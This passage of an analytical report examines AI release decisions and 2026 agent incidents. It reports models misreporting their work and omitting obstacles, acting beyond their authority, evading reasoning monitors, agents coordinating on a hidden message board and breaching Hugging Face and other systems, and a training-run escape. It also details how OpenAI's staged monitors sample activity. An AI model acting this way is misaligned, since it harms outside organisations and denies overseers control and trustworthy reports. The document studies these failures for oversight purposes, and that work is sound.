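OpenAI then changed its launch rules so that hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems can block a launch, even if nobody can measure them precisely and the A/B test looks good. Previously, it had mostly used tests for problems such as deception to track progress. The company also added sycophancy tests to the release process, planned an early trial for volunteers, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It did not say who judges whether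 a doubt is serious enough to block a launch, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it is following the new rule.

### Grok and the changes outside the gate

In May and July 2025, changes to the instructions for xAI's chatbot Grok altered its behaviour on the social network X. There is less public information about these changes than about the GPT-4o case, and most of it comes from short statements xAI posted on X.

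On 14 May, Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic, bypassing the company's review of prompt changes. In February, xAI had blamed an employee for an earlier prompt change, so it already had one warning that staff could alter the live product by themselves.

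xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor answers around the clock. The added checks are the most useful of these, because they can stop a bad change before it reaches users. Published prompts let outsiders spot a bad instruction, but usually only after it has taken effect, and outsiders can't confirm that the published text is the one in use.

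In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update to code that ran before the model received a request. The update was live for about 16 hours and restored old instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct and another to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. Grok then echoed extremist posts. xAI temporarily disabled the account's replies, removed the old code and rebuilt the surrounding system.

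xAI did not say whether anyone had reviewed or tested the July update. The promise it made in May covered employees who edit the prompt, but here a change to other code altered the instructions. The engineer at the pharmacy chain who shortened a list of symptoms exposed the same kind of gap.

xAI also said that the underlying model had not caused the fault, so tests of the model alone would have missed it. To find the cause, the company ran experiments on individual lines of the instructions and compared the results. If it had run a similar comparison between the old and new configurations before the update, with some extremist posts among the test cases, it would probably have seen the problem.

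### Claude's faulty servers

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic's engineers made routine server changes, and three faults followed in Claude: misrouted requests, stray characters and poorly chosen words. Nobody at the company had decided to release a worse model. Anthropic admitted that it took too long to notice the faults, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*.

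One of the faults degraded some of Claude Sonnet 4's answers from 5 August to 4 September, according to an Anthropic notice quoted by the software developer Willison (2025). An overlapping fault affected Sonnet 4 and the smaller Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. On 12 September, a week after supposedly resolving this second fault, Anthropic added that the fault had also affected Opus 3. Until then, Opus 3 users had no official notice of the problem.

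Anthropic told users that the first fault affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. It later reported that about 30% of the people using Claude Code during the fault had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. An incident report should give both the share of requests and the share of users affected, because each person sends many messages, and a fault in a small share of requests can still give a large share of users a bad answer.

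Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so one wrong word may barely change a test score. The results also varied enough by chance to hide a modest decline. Anthropic runs Claude on three hardware platforms, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that users stressed how difficult this is. The faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, which protected users but made the faults harder to reproduce.

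Anthropic promised evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use. It also planned better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. Testing the live servers addresses the routing fault directly, because a model can pass every test elsewhere and still give poor answers on a badly configured server. Anthropic did not say how many complaints should lead engineers to halt or reverse recent changes.

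The Claude Code faults of March and April 2026 partly show whether the company kept these promises. The old server faults had not returned, but the company's tests still did not cover some changes that could make answers worse.

### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to add GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it would not release the model. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessors in internal tests. It gave testers inaccurate accounts of what it had and hadn't done, and acted without asking for permission. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it sometimes used outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe.

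The model had improved in other ways. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was better than earlier models at avoiding "laziness", meaning that it was less likely to give up when a task became difficult. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes her describing a trade-off between this and staying within its authority. An agent asked to update a file it has no permission to change can stop and ask, or it can look for a way around the restriction. Training that rewards finished tasks may encourage looking for a way around it, so a release gate that combined everything into one score could have approved this model.

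In this case, someone who could stop the release learned of a finding, and the release was stopped. The decision also fits the rule OpenAI adopted after the GPT-4o update, under which deception can block a launch, although OpenAI has not publicly linked the two.

The circumstances made it easier for OpenAI to refuse the release. GPT-6 Astra had been available since early September, so users still had a working service without the upgrade. OpenAI was also under close scrutiny after its agents' breach of Hugging Face in July and a further escape during training on 20 September. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the company said GPT-6.1 Astra was not the model in the September incident. But releasing a second model that exceeded its authority would have been unusually hard to defend that month. The case is good evidence that the gate can stop a release,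 but weaker evidence that it would do so when OpenAI has more to lose by refusing or faces no outside scrutiny.

OpenAI did not publish any scores for the model or any threshold that the model had missed. Jain explained the decision, but the press reports do not say who made it. The procedure in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may not have applied, because the abilities it covers do not include dishonest reporting about ordinary work.

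The comparison with earlier models also has a weakness, because the live model may itself be worse than its predecessors. On the day OpenAI confirmed its decision, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out simulated cyberattacks unprompted far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026). GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, was therefore worse than earlier models in at least one respect. If each new model only has to match the live one, every decline that gets through lowers the standard for the next release, whereas a fixed limit would keep the standard the same.

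Engadget reports that OpenAI planned to investigate the cause, keep the same base model for future versions and use training that rewards the correct behaviour. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* says the company did not say whether it would continue to test GPT-6.1 Astra internally. In November, OpenAI gave the model as an example of what it holds back when it needs "more time to meet our safety standards". That sounds more like a delay than the cancellation the press described, but the next model was ready by then.

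### Releasing GPT-6.2 Astra

On 17 November 2026, seven weeks after withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a more efficient model, GPT-6.2 Sol. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI promised better results on demanding tasks from less generated text. It published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) the same day. The table lists the card's disclosures about Astra, as quoted in a critical review by the blogger thezvi.

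| Finding | What OpenAI did | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| More likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting its work | Expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour in general | Users may think a task is more complete than it is |
| Less resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals | Adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses | thezvi considers the problem only partly mitigated |
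| More signs that it recognises tests | Disclosed the change | Test scores are a less reliable guide to live use |
| Better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning | Expanded monitoring and strengthened containment during training and testing | thezvi sees no plan to correct the weakness itself |
| Critical ability in cybersecurity, and High in biology and chemistry and in improving AI | Applied its strongest safeguards yet and limited the version with fewer cybersecurity refusals to a separately approved group | The safeguards have to hold against users and against the model itself |

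OpenAI appears to justify the release mainly on the grounds that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those with long tasks, and that several safeguards surround it. thezvi objects that the newer model could be less aligned despite similar scores if it recognises tests more often. That is a fair reason to give the scores less weight, although models that recognise tests don't always behave better in them.

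Relying on monitors that read the model's reasoning is harder to justify when the model has become better at evading them. thezvi accepts that monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. A risk owner who relied on these monitors would need to specify the detection rate below which the release decision would be reconsidered.

The omitted obstacles matter more because the model may be used for AI research. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its High threshold for helping to improve AI. OpenAI's risk analysis warns that a model could give researchers misleading accounts of experiments, and that such work may look ordinary and cause harm only later. A model that leaves out obstacles might do this without any plan to deceive. If a researcher used the model to test a safeguard and the model didn't mention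 that half the tests had crashed, a later release decision could rely on tests that were never completed.

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it reported its work to users, then released GPT-6.2 Astra with a similar problem. The two decisions may still be consistent, because leaving out an obstacle can be less serious than misreporting an action, and the newer model may have been much better at staying within its authority. But OpenAI has published no results for GPT-6.1 Astra, so readers can't tell how much the two models differed or how serious a problem must be for OpenAI to withhold a model.

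OpenAI may have turned the earlier finding into a permanent test. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, lists two tests of honesty towards users, one about programming and one with a broken search tool. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) was published on 7 October, nine days after OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. It includes an honesty test called "Blocker Deception", as does the card for GPT-6.2. The name and timing suggest that OpenAI added the test in response to GPT-6.1 Astra, but the company may have been developing it anyway.

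The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the outside tester SecureBio, gives a dated account of another part of the decision. It describes a test of whether the model would help someone evade the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. SecureBio received access on 26 October and tested an early variant without the separate filters that block dangerous biology requests. This variant refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier models tested in the same way had refused all of them. In some cases it replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one and then helped, so a user might have applied the same method to the original sequence.

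SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November. The updated variant refused every request even without the filters. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. Every variant with the filters on had refused the requests, so the fault affected only the second layer of protection. OpenAI still had reason to fix it, because attackers may get around the filters and the company may switch them off for trusted users.

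This is the best-documented link between a finding and a release in the five cases. However, SecureBio checked the repair with the same requests that had exposed the fault, so the model might still help with similar requests on other topics.

Outside testers disagreed about the model's biological abilities. Sequitur Research found large improvements, according to thezvi, while SecureBio found mixed changes and no clear jump. The testers may have measured different skills, but a person deciding on safeguards has to explain which result they relied on. After the release, the company Gray Swan tested how often models exploited gaps in a scoring system instead of doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios, the lowest rate of any model tested, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. The low rate is encouraging, but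 a model that does the task properly may still leave obstacles out of its report.

OpenAI can also revise its reasons for a release afterward. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, it expanded the discussion of limitations in the system card and warned that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The change log shows that this warning was missing at release. An undated edit would have made the original decision look more cautious than it was.

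### Where the cases differ

In all five cases, the companies write that "we" made the decision and do not name a risk owner. The cases differ mainly in whether anyone had a warning before the release and whether the rules gave that warning any weight in the decision.

| Case | Known warning before release | Link between finding and decision | Evidence from outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Some testers felt uneasy | Failed, because their doubts could not outweigh a popular trial | Users' reactions after release |
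| Grok | None made public | Failed, because one change avoided review and the review of the other is unknown | Public posts by Grok |
| Claude's servers | None made public | Failed, because tests missed the faults and staff did not connect complaints to recent changes | Users' complaints |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results for honesty and staying within authority | Held | None on the tests themselves |
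| GPT-6.2 Astra | Several regressions, including one found by SecureBio | Held for the DNA test; unclear for honesty, because OpenAI published no limit | SecureBio's dated report |

The useful fix for each of the first three failures was to extend the release gate to something it had not covered. Stricter thresholds would not have prevented them. GPT-4o passed its tests because none of them measured sycophancy. xAI needed a gate that covered all the code around its prompts, and Anthropic needed to test the servers that were answering customers.

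These cases can't show how often release gates work, because a company has little reason to announce that it repaired a weak model before launch, and a bad release may go unnoticed. Even the GPT-6.1 Astra case became public through a newspaper report, which OpenAI then confirmed.

A company's own account may also leave out the finding that matters most. In its first explanation of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, but it did not mention the testers' doubts until a second explanation later that week. Willison (2025) criticised the first as "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good report on a service outage. Readers of the first explanation alone would have learned about a mistake in training, but not that OpenAI had launched the model despite a warning.

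Some warnings may never reach even the people who write such an account. An engineer who sees three strange answers and dismisses them as chance has no reason to record them. If the same fault later harms users, investigators will find no record of those answers and may honestly report that nobody knew about the fault. Anthropic and xAI mention no early doubts among their staff, which could mean that nobody had any or that nobody wrote them down.

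A developer could reduce this problem by asking testers for a short written opinion before every launch, dated and linked to the release decision. After twenty launches, the company could count how often testers' unease had preceded a real fault and how often it had been a false alarm. OpenAI had no published figure of this kind in April 2025, when it had to weigh the unease of a few testers against the results of a popular trial.

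## Case reports of incidents involving AI agents

When an AI agent oversteps its task, staff may have less than an hour to decide whether to stop it, whereas a developer can spend days weighing a tester's doubts before a launch. Four incidents in 2026, three at OpenAI and one at Anthropic, tested how developers make that decision about agents. At least three happened during training or evaluation, when no release gate separated the model from the outside world. The developers supplied most of the dates.

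### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring how well they could find and exploit security flaws, and it had left out many of the safeguards it uses in its products. Most of the activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traces the problem to training runs in May, in which agents with no permission to communicate began leaving messages for each other on a shared internal service and some agents reached the internet.

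An internal team noticed both in late May. When the same service failed more than five weeks later, in early July, the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about the message board or what it meant.

The second warning did reach someone who could act. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about unusual activity, and responders traced it to the evaluation and the message board. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not have to stop. The report does not explain this advice, but in a test of hacking skills it is easy to take signs of hacking as proof that the test is working. A rule for stopping such a test therefore has to list things the test should never produce, such as messages between agents in separate runs.

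On 4 July the agents' heavy use knocked out the shared service. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control over it, so they took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, fixed the known weakness and rebuilt it. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again by another route. The repair had fixed one software flaw, but the agents still tended to look for ways to reach the internet. OpenAI could have restarted with a few closely watched agents, as in a canary release, which would have given it a chance to see this behaviour before hundreds of runs were under way.

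OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. Axios says more bluntly in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

Daniel Alabi, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, had criticised the test a month before these details came out. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports his argument that OpenAI judged the risk only at the start, although a long task can create new risks as it proceeds. He wants a new decision on whether to continue each time an agent acquires an ability or tool. The later timeline supports him, because the agents' abilities had visibly changed by late May, by 27 June and by 5 July, and each time nobody halted the evaluations for longer than it took to repair the service.

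### From breach to notice

Between 11 and 13 July, agents looking for answers to the evaluation ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and took credentials, source code and a private dataset. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, according to the blogger Dubach. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that on 16 July Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an autonomous agent and said it had told law enforcement, but it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

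OpenAI's next alert, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, was about its own systems, which the agents had also attacked by then. The agents kept gaining access for nearly five hours after the alert. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation that day, and early on 20 July responders removed the accounts the agents had created. They also found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these after its own breach, so the companies realised they were probably investigating the same event.

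OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July. On 25 July, five days after connecting the research model to the breach, it stopped all training and use of that model, which was the main one involved. The same day, Fortune (2026) reported that AI safety experts thought the models might already have crossed into a risk category for which OpenAI's own policy required a pause in development. OpenAI had not publicly accepted that view when it stopped the model, since it did not rate any model Critical until September.

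CrowdStrike, a security company hired by OpenAI, helped validate the key findings, and outside researchers separately investigated the agents' behaviour. Hugging Face's records also confirm the attack. The early warnings, however, occurred inside OpenAI, so the public depends much more on the company's account of them.

### Three other incidents

In June, an OpenAI agent accessed public and non-public files linked to an older data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the government in September. iTnews says the incident became public in late September and also affected other federal and state data repositories. iTnews does not say whether the agent was in training, under evaluation, in internal use or in a public product. This makes the case hard to interpret, because OpenAI can close a training environment, but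 a fault in a product could recur with any customer.

The date of discovery suggests that OpenAI found the Medicare access by reviewing past activity. The company has been doing such reviews of its models since the July breach, and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The four incidents are therefore a small and probably unrepresentative sample of such incidents.

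Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) names Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Malicious software that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 systems. The disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's and shows that more than one company had weak test environments.

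The last incident happened on 20 September, when an OpenAI research model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet from an environment that should have had no connection. Business Today reports that OpenAI's monitors flagged the access within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run and paused training of its most capable models.

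The Associated Press linked the pause to summer incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites, but the escape is the more likely trigger. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, so it must have begun on the day of the escape.

The table puts the dates side by side. A dash marks a step for which the accounts cited here give no date.

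| | Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | Medicare portal (OpenAI) | Three organisations (Anthropic) | Training run (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of the model | Evaluation | Unclear | Evaluation | Training |
| Event | 11–13 July | June | From April | 20 September |
| Detection by the developer | 19 July | August | — | 20 September |
| Containment | 13 July by Hugging Face, 19–20 July by OpenAI | — | — | 20 September |
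| Notice to those affected | 20 July | September | — | — |
| Public disclosure by the developer | 21 July | Late September | 30 July | By 25 September |
| Change of rule | New training and monitoring rules, announced 18 August | Australian law, proposed 10 November | Pause of riskier training, announced 31 August | Training without live internet, from 1 October |
| Event to detection | 8 days | 1 to 3 months | — | 15 minutes |
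| Event to notice | 9 days | 2 to 4 months | — | — |
| Event to disclosure | 10 days | 12 to 17 weeks | 13 to 17 weeks | At most 5 days |
| Event to change of rule | 38 days | 19 to 23 weeks | 17 to 22 weeks | 11 days |

The eight days for Hugging Face are counted from the breach. An OpenAI team had first seen agents using the message board and the internet in late May, and the company took about eight weeks from then to understand what was happening. The same response can therefore look quick or slow depending on the start date.

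The drop from 8 days to 15 minutes suggests that OpenAI's monitoring improved, but the two events also differed in other ways. In July, many agents worked together across several evaluations that had no monitors for this kind of behaviour. In September, a single training run escaped while the company was already on high alert.

### Pauses and new rules

After the July breach, OpenAI stopped its frontier models in research from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then decided case by case which work could restart. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The company moved safety and alignment work into the new environments first,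 which makes sense because a pause that also stops safety research delays the evidence needed to end it.

Anthropic also halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

The controls OpenAI announced in August did not prevent the September escape 33 days later. Before resuming this time, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of the research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes, some of which let them reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown mechanisms, and barred live internet access during frontier training.

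OpenAI says the exercise found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors. This does not rule out a difficult route, and in July agents worked for days on one. The company also says the agents keep testing the environments, which is a better safeguard than a single exercise because the software around a model changes constantly.

The incidents also led OpenAI to widen its monitoring. Before July, its monitors covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the evaluation that led to the breach. In August the company began requiring monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, starting with models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra models, it also required monitoring of all other work with tools. It estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored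 models. A developer under pressure to save money might exempt work that looks harmless, and OpenAI had left its evaluations unmonitored because it considered other work riskier.

The monitoring works in stages, so most activity gets only a check that takes little compute. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* describes small classifiers that look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. A second model reviews what they flag, including the agent's reasoning and tool use. An investigating agent can then read the full history. For sensitive work, the software also compares that history with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

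OpenAI is not yet sure that the classifiers recognise unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends a random 5% of the activity they do not flag to the second stage. If the classifiers missed some behaviour completely, it would have to occur about 14 times for an even chance that at least one case reached the reviewer. This sampling works for common misconduct but would probably miss a single dangerous act.

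On 27 June the alert arrived and the run continued, so better monitors would not have changed that decision. The change relevant to that failure is a new protocol on who may pause a run, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. OpenAI is also writing triggers for escalation, including attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. Under such a trigger, the message board alone should have been enough for the June alert to go to more senior staff.

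Later in the year OpenAI added the disclosure targets and the safety reviews before each stage of a model's use. The reviews are a direct response to the July breach, when OpenAI learned that it could not rely on isolation alone to contain a capable model. The disclosure targets would not have applied to that breach.

### A replay and a live alarm

To find out whether the new monitors would have helped, OpenAI ran them on the recorded activity from July. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) and the press coverage of it report that the monitors would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment, and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. These are OpenAI's own figures, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation.

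The two figures are hard to reconcile with the July timeline. According to the technical report, agents were on the internet just after midnight on 8 July, about 76 hours before they first obtained secrets from Hugging Face. An alert 30 minutes after they got online would have come three days before the breach. The replay's timing seems to start late on 9 July, when an agent that had broken out of its isolated environment also reached the internet. By then, agents had broken into a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal.

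If that reading is right, the alert would have come in time for Hugging Face but too late for the Modal customer. OpenAI's claim that responders could have acted "well before our models were able to access external services", quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, would then be overstated.

A replay is weaker evidence than a live test, partly because OpenAI already knew what had happened. During its investigation, it had also deliberately improved its monitors' ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour involved. If the newer system benefited from that work, the replay tested it on familiar material. Kadir's checker for leaked answers is an example of how badly such a test can mislead.

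The July agents were also easy to monitor because they wrote openly about cheating and attacking in their reasoning, which the reviewing models partly rely on. Fortune points out that research, including work at Anthropic, has found that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its motivations. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company designs its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in their reasoning. A replay of agents that wrote so openly can't show whether that training has worked.

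A replay also doesn't measure false alarms unless someone runs the same monitors on ordinary activity and counts them. More importantly, an alert only helps if people act on it. On 27 June people investigated a real alert and let the run continue, and on 19 July agents kept gaining access for hours after one. Still, a margin of 30 hours leaves time for a slow response. The replay is decent evidence that software could have recognised signs in the July records in time, but much weaker evidence that staff would have stopped the agents.

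The September escape was an unplanned live test. According to OpenAI, someone was reviewing the alert within 18 minutes of the escape, and the central stop control would add only 35 seconds to that.

Whether 18 minutes is fast enough depends on what an agent can do in that time. On 11 July, agents posted live Hugging Face credentials to their message board 26 minutes after they first obtained secrets from the company's servers. A responder who started reviewing after 18 minutes and stopped the run at once would have prevented this, but one who used the full hour that OpenAI's rules allow would have been too late.

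The September case is also only one success, and the company would not know about an escape that its monitors missed. OpenAI says it tests the monitors on simulated attacks and also audits current activity. The most informative exercise would be an unannounced drill that measures the time from a planted escape until the run stops, because it would test the people as well as the software.

### From test environments to products

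The July breach happened during an evaluation meant to find the upper limit of the models' hacking ability, so it does not show how often ChatGPT or a customer's agent will attack someone. OpenAI ran the evaluation without the filters that block dangerous requests in its products, and gave some agents far more time to reason than customers can buy. Agents were more likely to join the message board the more they reasoned.

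Many of the tasks may have been impossible. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent that could neither solve its task nor give up had a strong incentive to look elsewhere for the answer. Most customers don't set such tasks, but an office agent may well encounter a missing file or a broken link. Agents in the May training runs first improvised when files were missing.

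After the breach, OpenAI measured how often models tried to compromise infrastructure on the same evaluation with and without ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. In the company's early results, adding these reduced the rate more than a hundredfold in some cases, but not all.

Even a hundredfold reduction in break-in attempts may leave many if enough people use the product. Suppose agents tried to break into an outside system in one of every 100 test runs, and in one of every 10,000 runs with the product's safeguards. A million runs with the safeguards would still include 100 attempts. But few customers ask for anything like these hacking tasks, so the real number could be far lower. We therefore cannot estimate from the breach whether such attempts would be common or rare in products.

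The reduction is also specific to a particular set-up. A business that builds its own agent on an OpenAI model writes its own instructions and chooses its own tools, so it can't assume that the agent will behave like ChatGPT. It would have to run a comparable test itself.

The evidence about ability carries over best to customer use. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the breach, and customers were using the same model behind additional safeguards. Anyone who gets past those safeguards may be able to use much of the ability that the agents showed in July.

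Tests of single agents can also miss what happens when several interact. One agent paused after noting in its reasoning that it should not harm real systems, then went ahead after another agent posted a "GO" message on a shared board. Other agents saw the same board and refused to take part. A company whose agents share a workspace should therefore test them together, and include messages in which the sender gives permission without the authority to do so.

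There is some evidence of similar conduct in ordinary work. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the long-running model OpenAI tried out internally was acting to get around a security scanner, according to the model's own message to its user. The model was not taking a hacking test. The case does not show how common such behaviour is, but it weakens the argument that agents overstep their limits only in response to a test.

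Developers and security specialists disagree about how much to blame the models for these incidents. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of them. The timeline partly supports this view, since agents in separate runs shared one set of credentials and many of the passwords they used were already public. But OpenAI added controls, and agents found another way out within about a day in July and again in September.

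The experts' advice is useful to a deployer even if they are only half right, because a deployer can restrict an agent's access without waiting for a better model. Australia's Home Affairs department has likewise ordered a stocktake of government systems by March 2027, to find weak configurations that agents could exploit. The pharmacy chain's assistant can look up orders and little else, so it has few ways to harm outsiders. If the chain later let it send email or browse the web, the chief pharmacist's acceptance would no longer cover the system, even if the model and the list of symptoms stayed the same.

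## Outside reviews and surveys of practice

Outsiders can check OpenAI's account of the warnings before the Hugging Face breach only by seeing what the company saw.

The pharmacy chain's independent reviewer discovered the unapproved change of 2 April because she could read the logs. If the chain had published only D-32 and A-12, an outsider would have found both documents sound and concluded that version 43 was live with symptom list 6. Readers can judge whether the reasoning in a published account is consistent, but they can't tell what the company left out.

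### What a reviewer needs

Anthropic has named four conditions for outside evaluation of its most advanced models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Evaluators need enough expertise to notice when a test has failed, for example because the model is only pretending to be aligned. They also need financial and operational independence, access that extends to how the company trained its models and how its safeguards work, and freedom to publish what they observe.

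Outside reviewers need access to people as well as documents. Staff who wrote a document before anyone planned a review had no reason to shape it for the reviewer, and interviews can bring out what the document omits. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has carried out many of the recent reviews. When METR (2025) reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic, the company supplied internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

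Reviewers also need time. Under the EU Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, according to the blog post *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by miclchen. SecureBio had 15 weekdays with GPT-6.2 Astra, though only to address a narrow question. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long.

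Outsiders may be unable to retest a model after a repair if they lack time or access. OpenAI said its own tests confirmed that it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards. But the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's word that the released version was safe.

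### METR's reviews of developers

Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports in place of its earlier promise to pause, so it matters whether the reports' arguments are sound. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR read the unredacted version and judged the redactions in the public one against four criteria. Unlike ordinary readers, a reviewer who has read a redacted passage can tell whether the redaction hides a trade secret or a weak argument.

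In May METR challenged another Anthropic report, on the risk of a catastrophe if Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automated research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that, even with planned changes, the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model. METR objected to its sample size and the framing of its questions, and noted that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR expected Anthropic to publish a revised report.

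The conclusion may still have been right. But Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in February, about three months before METR objected, so the objection could not affect the release decision.

A review tied to a release can also miss what a company does with unreleased models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how staff used and monitored them. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" (a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not make it very hard to shut down. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR argues that regular assessments of whole companies are more promising than assessments of single models at release.

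None of the four companies could veto the report, but each could have left the exercise without public notice, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR acknowledges that it depends on good working relationships with developers. It challenged few redactions and left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions, so it is safer to treat its published criticisms as a minimum.

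The same reviewer can have less freedom under a different contract. In June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

METR's longest review of the year examined how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. It ran from 12 August to 29 October and drew on training records, results from unreleased models and staff interviews, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR concluded that the pace had roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. On one measure, METR found an acceleration of 1.9 times, compared with 1.7 in a recent Anthropic system card, because METR included newer, unreleased models.

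The result may bear on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company appears to have crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged, "We redacted a lot". He argued that the details could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a serious reason, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement. This is still better than trusting only Anthropic's, since METR does not sell the models.

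### Six days at OpenAI

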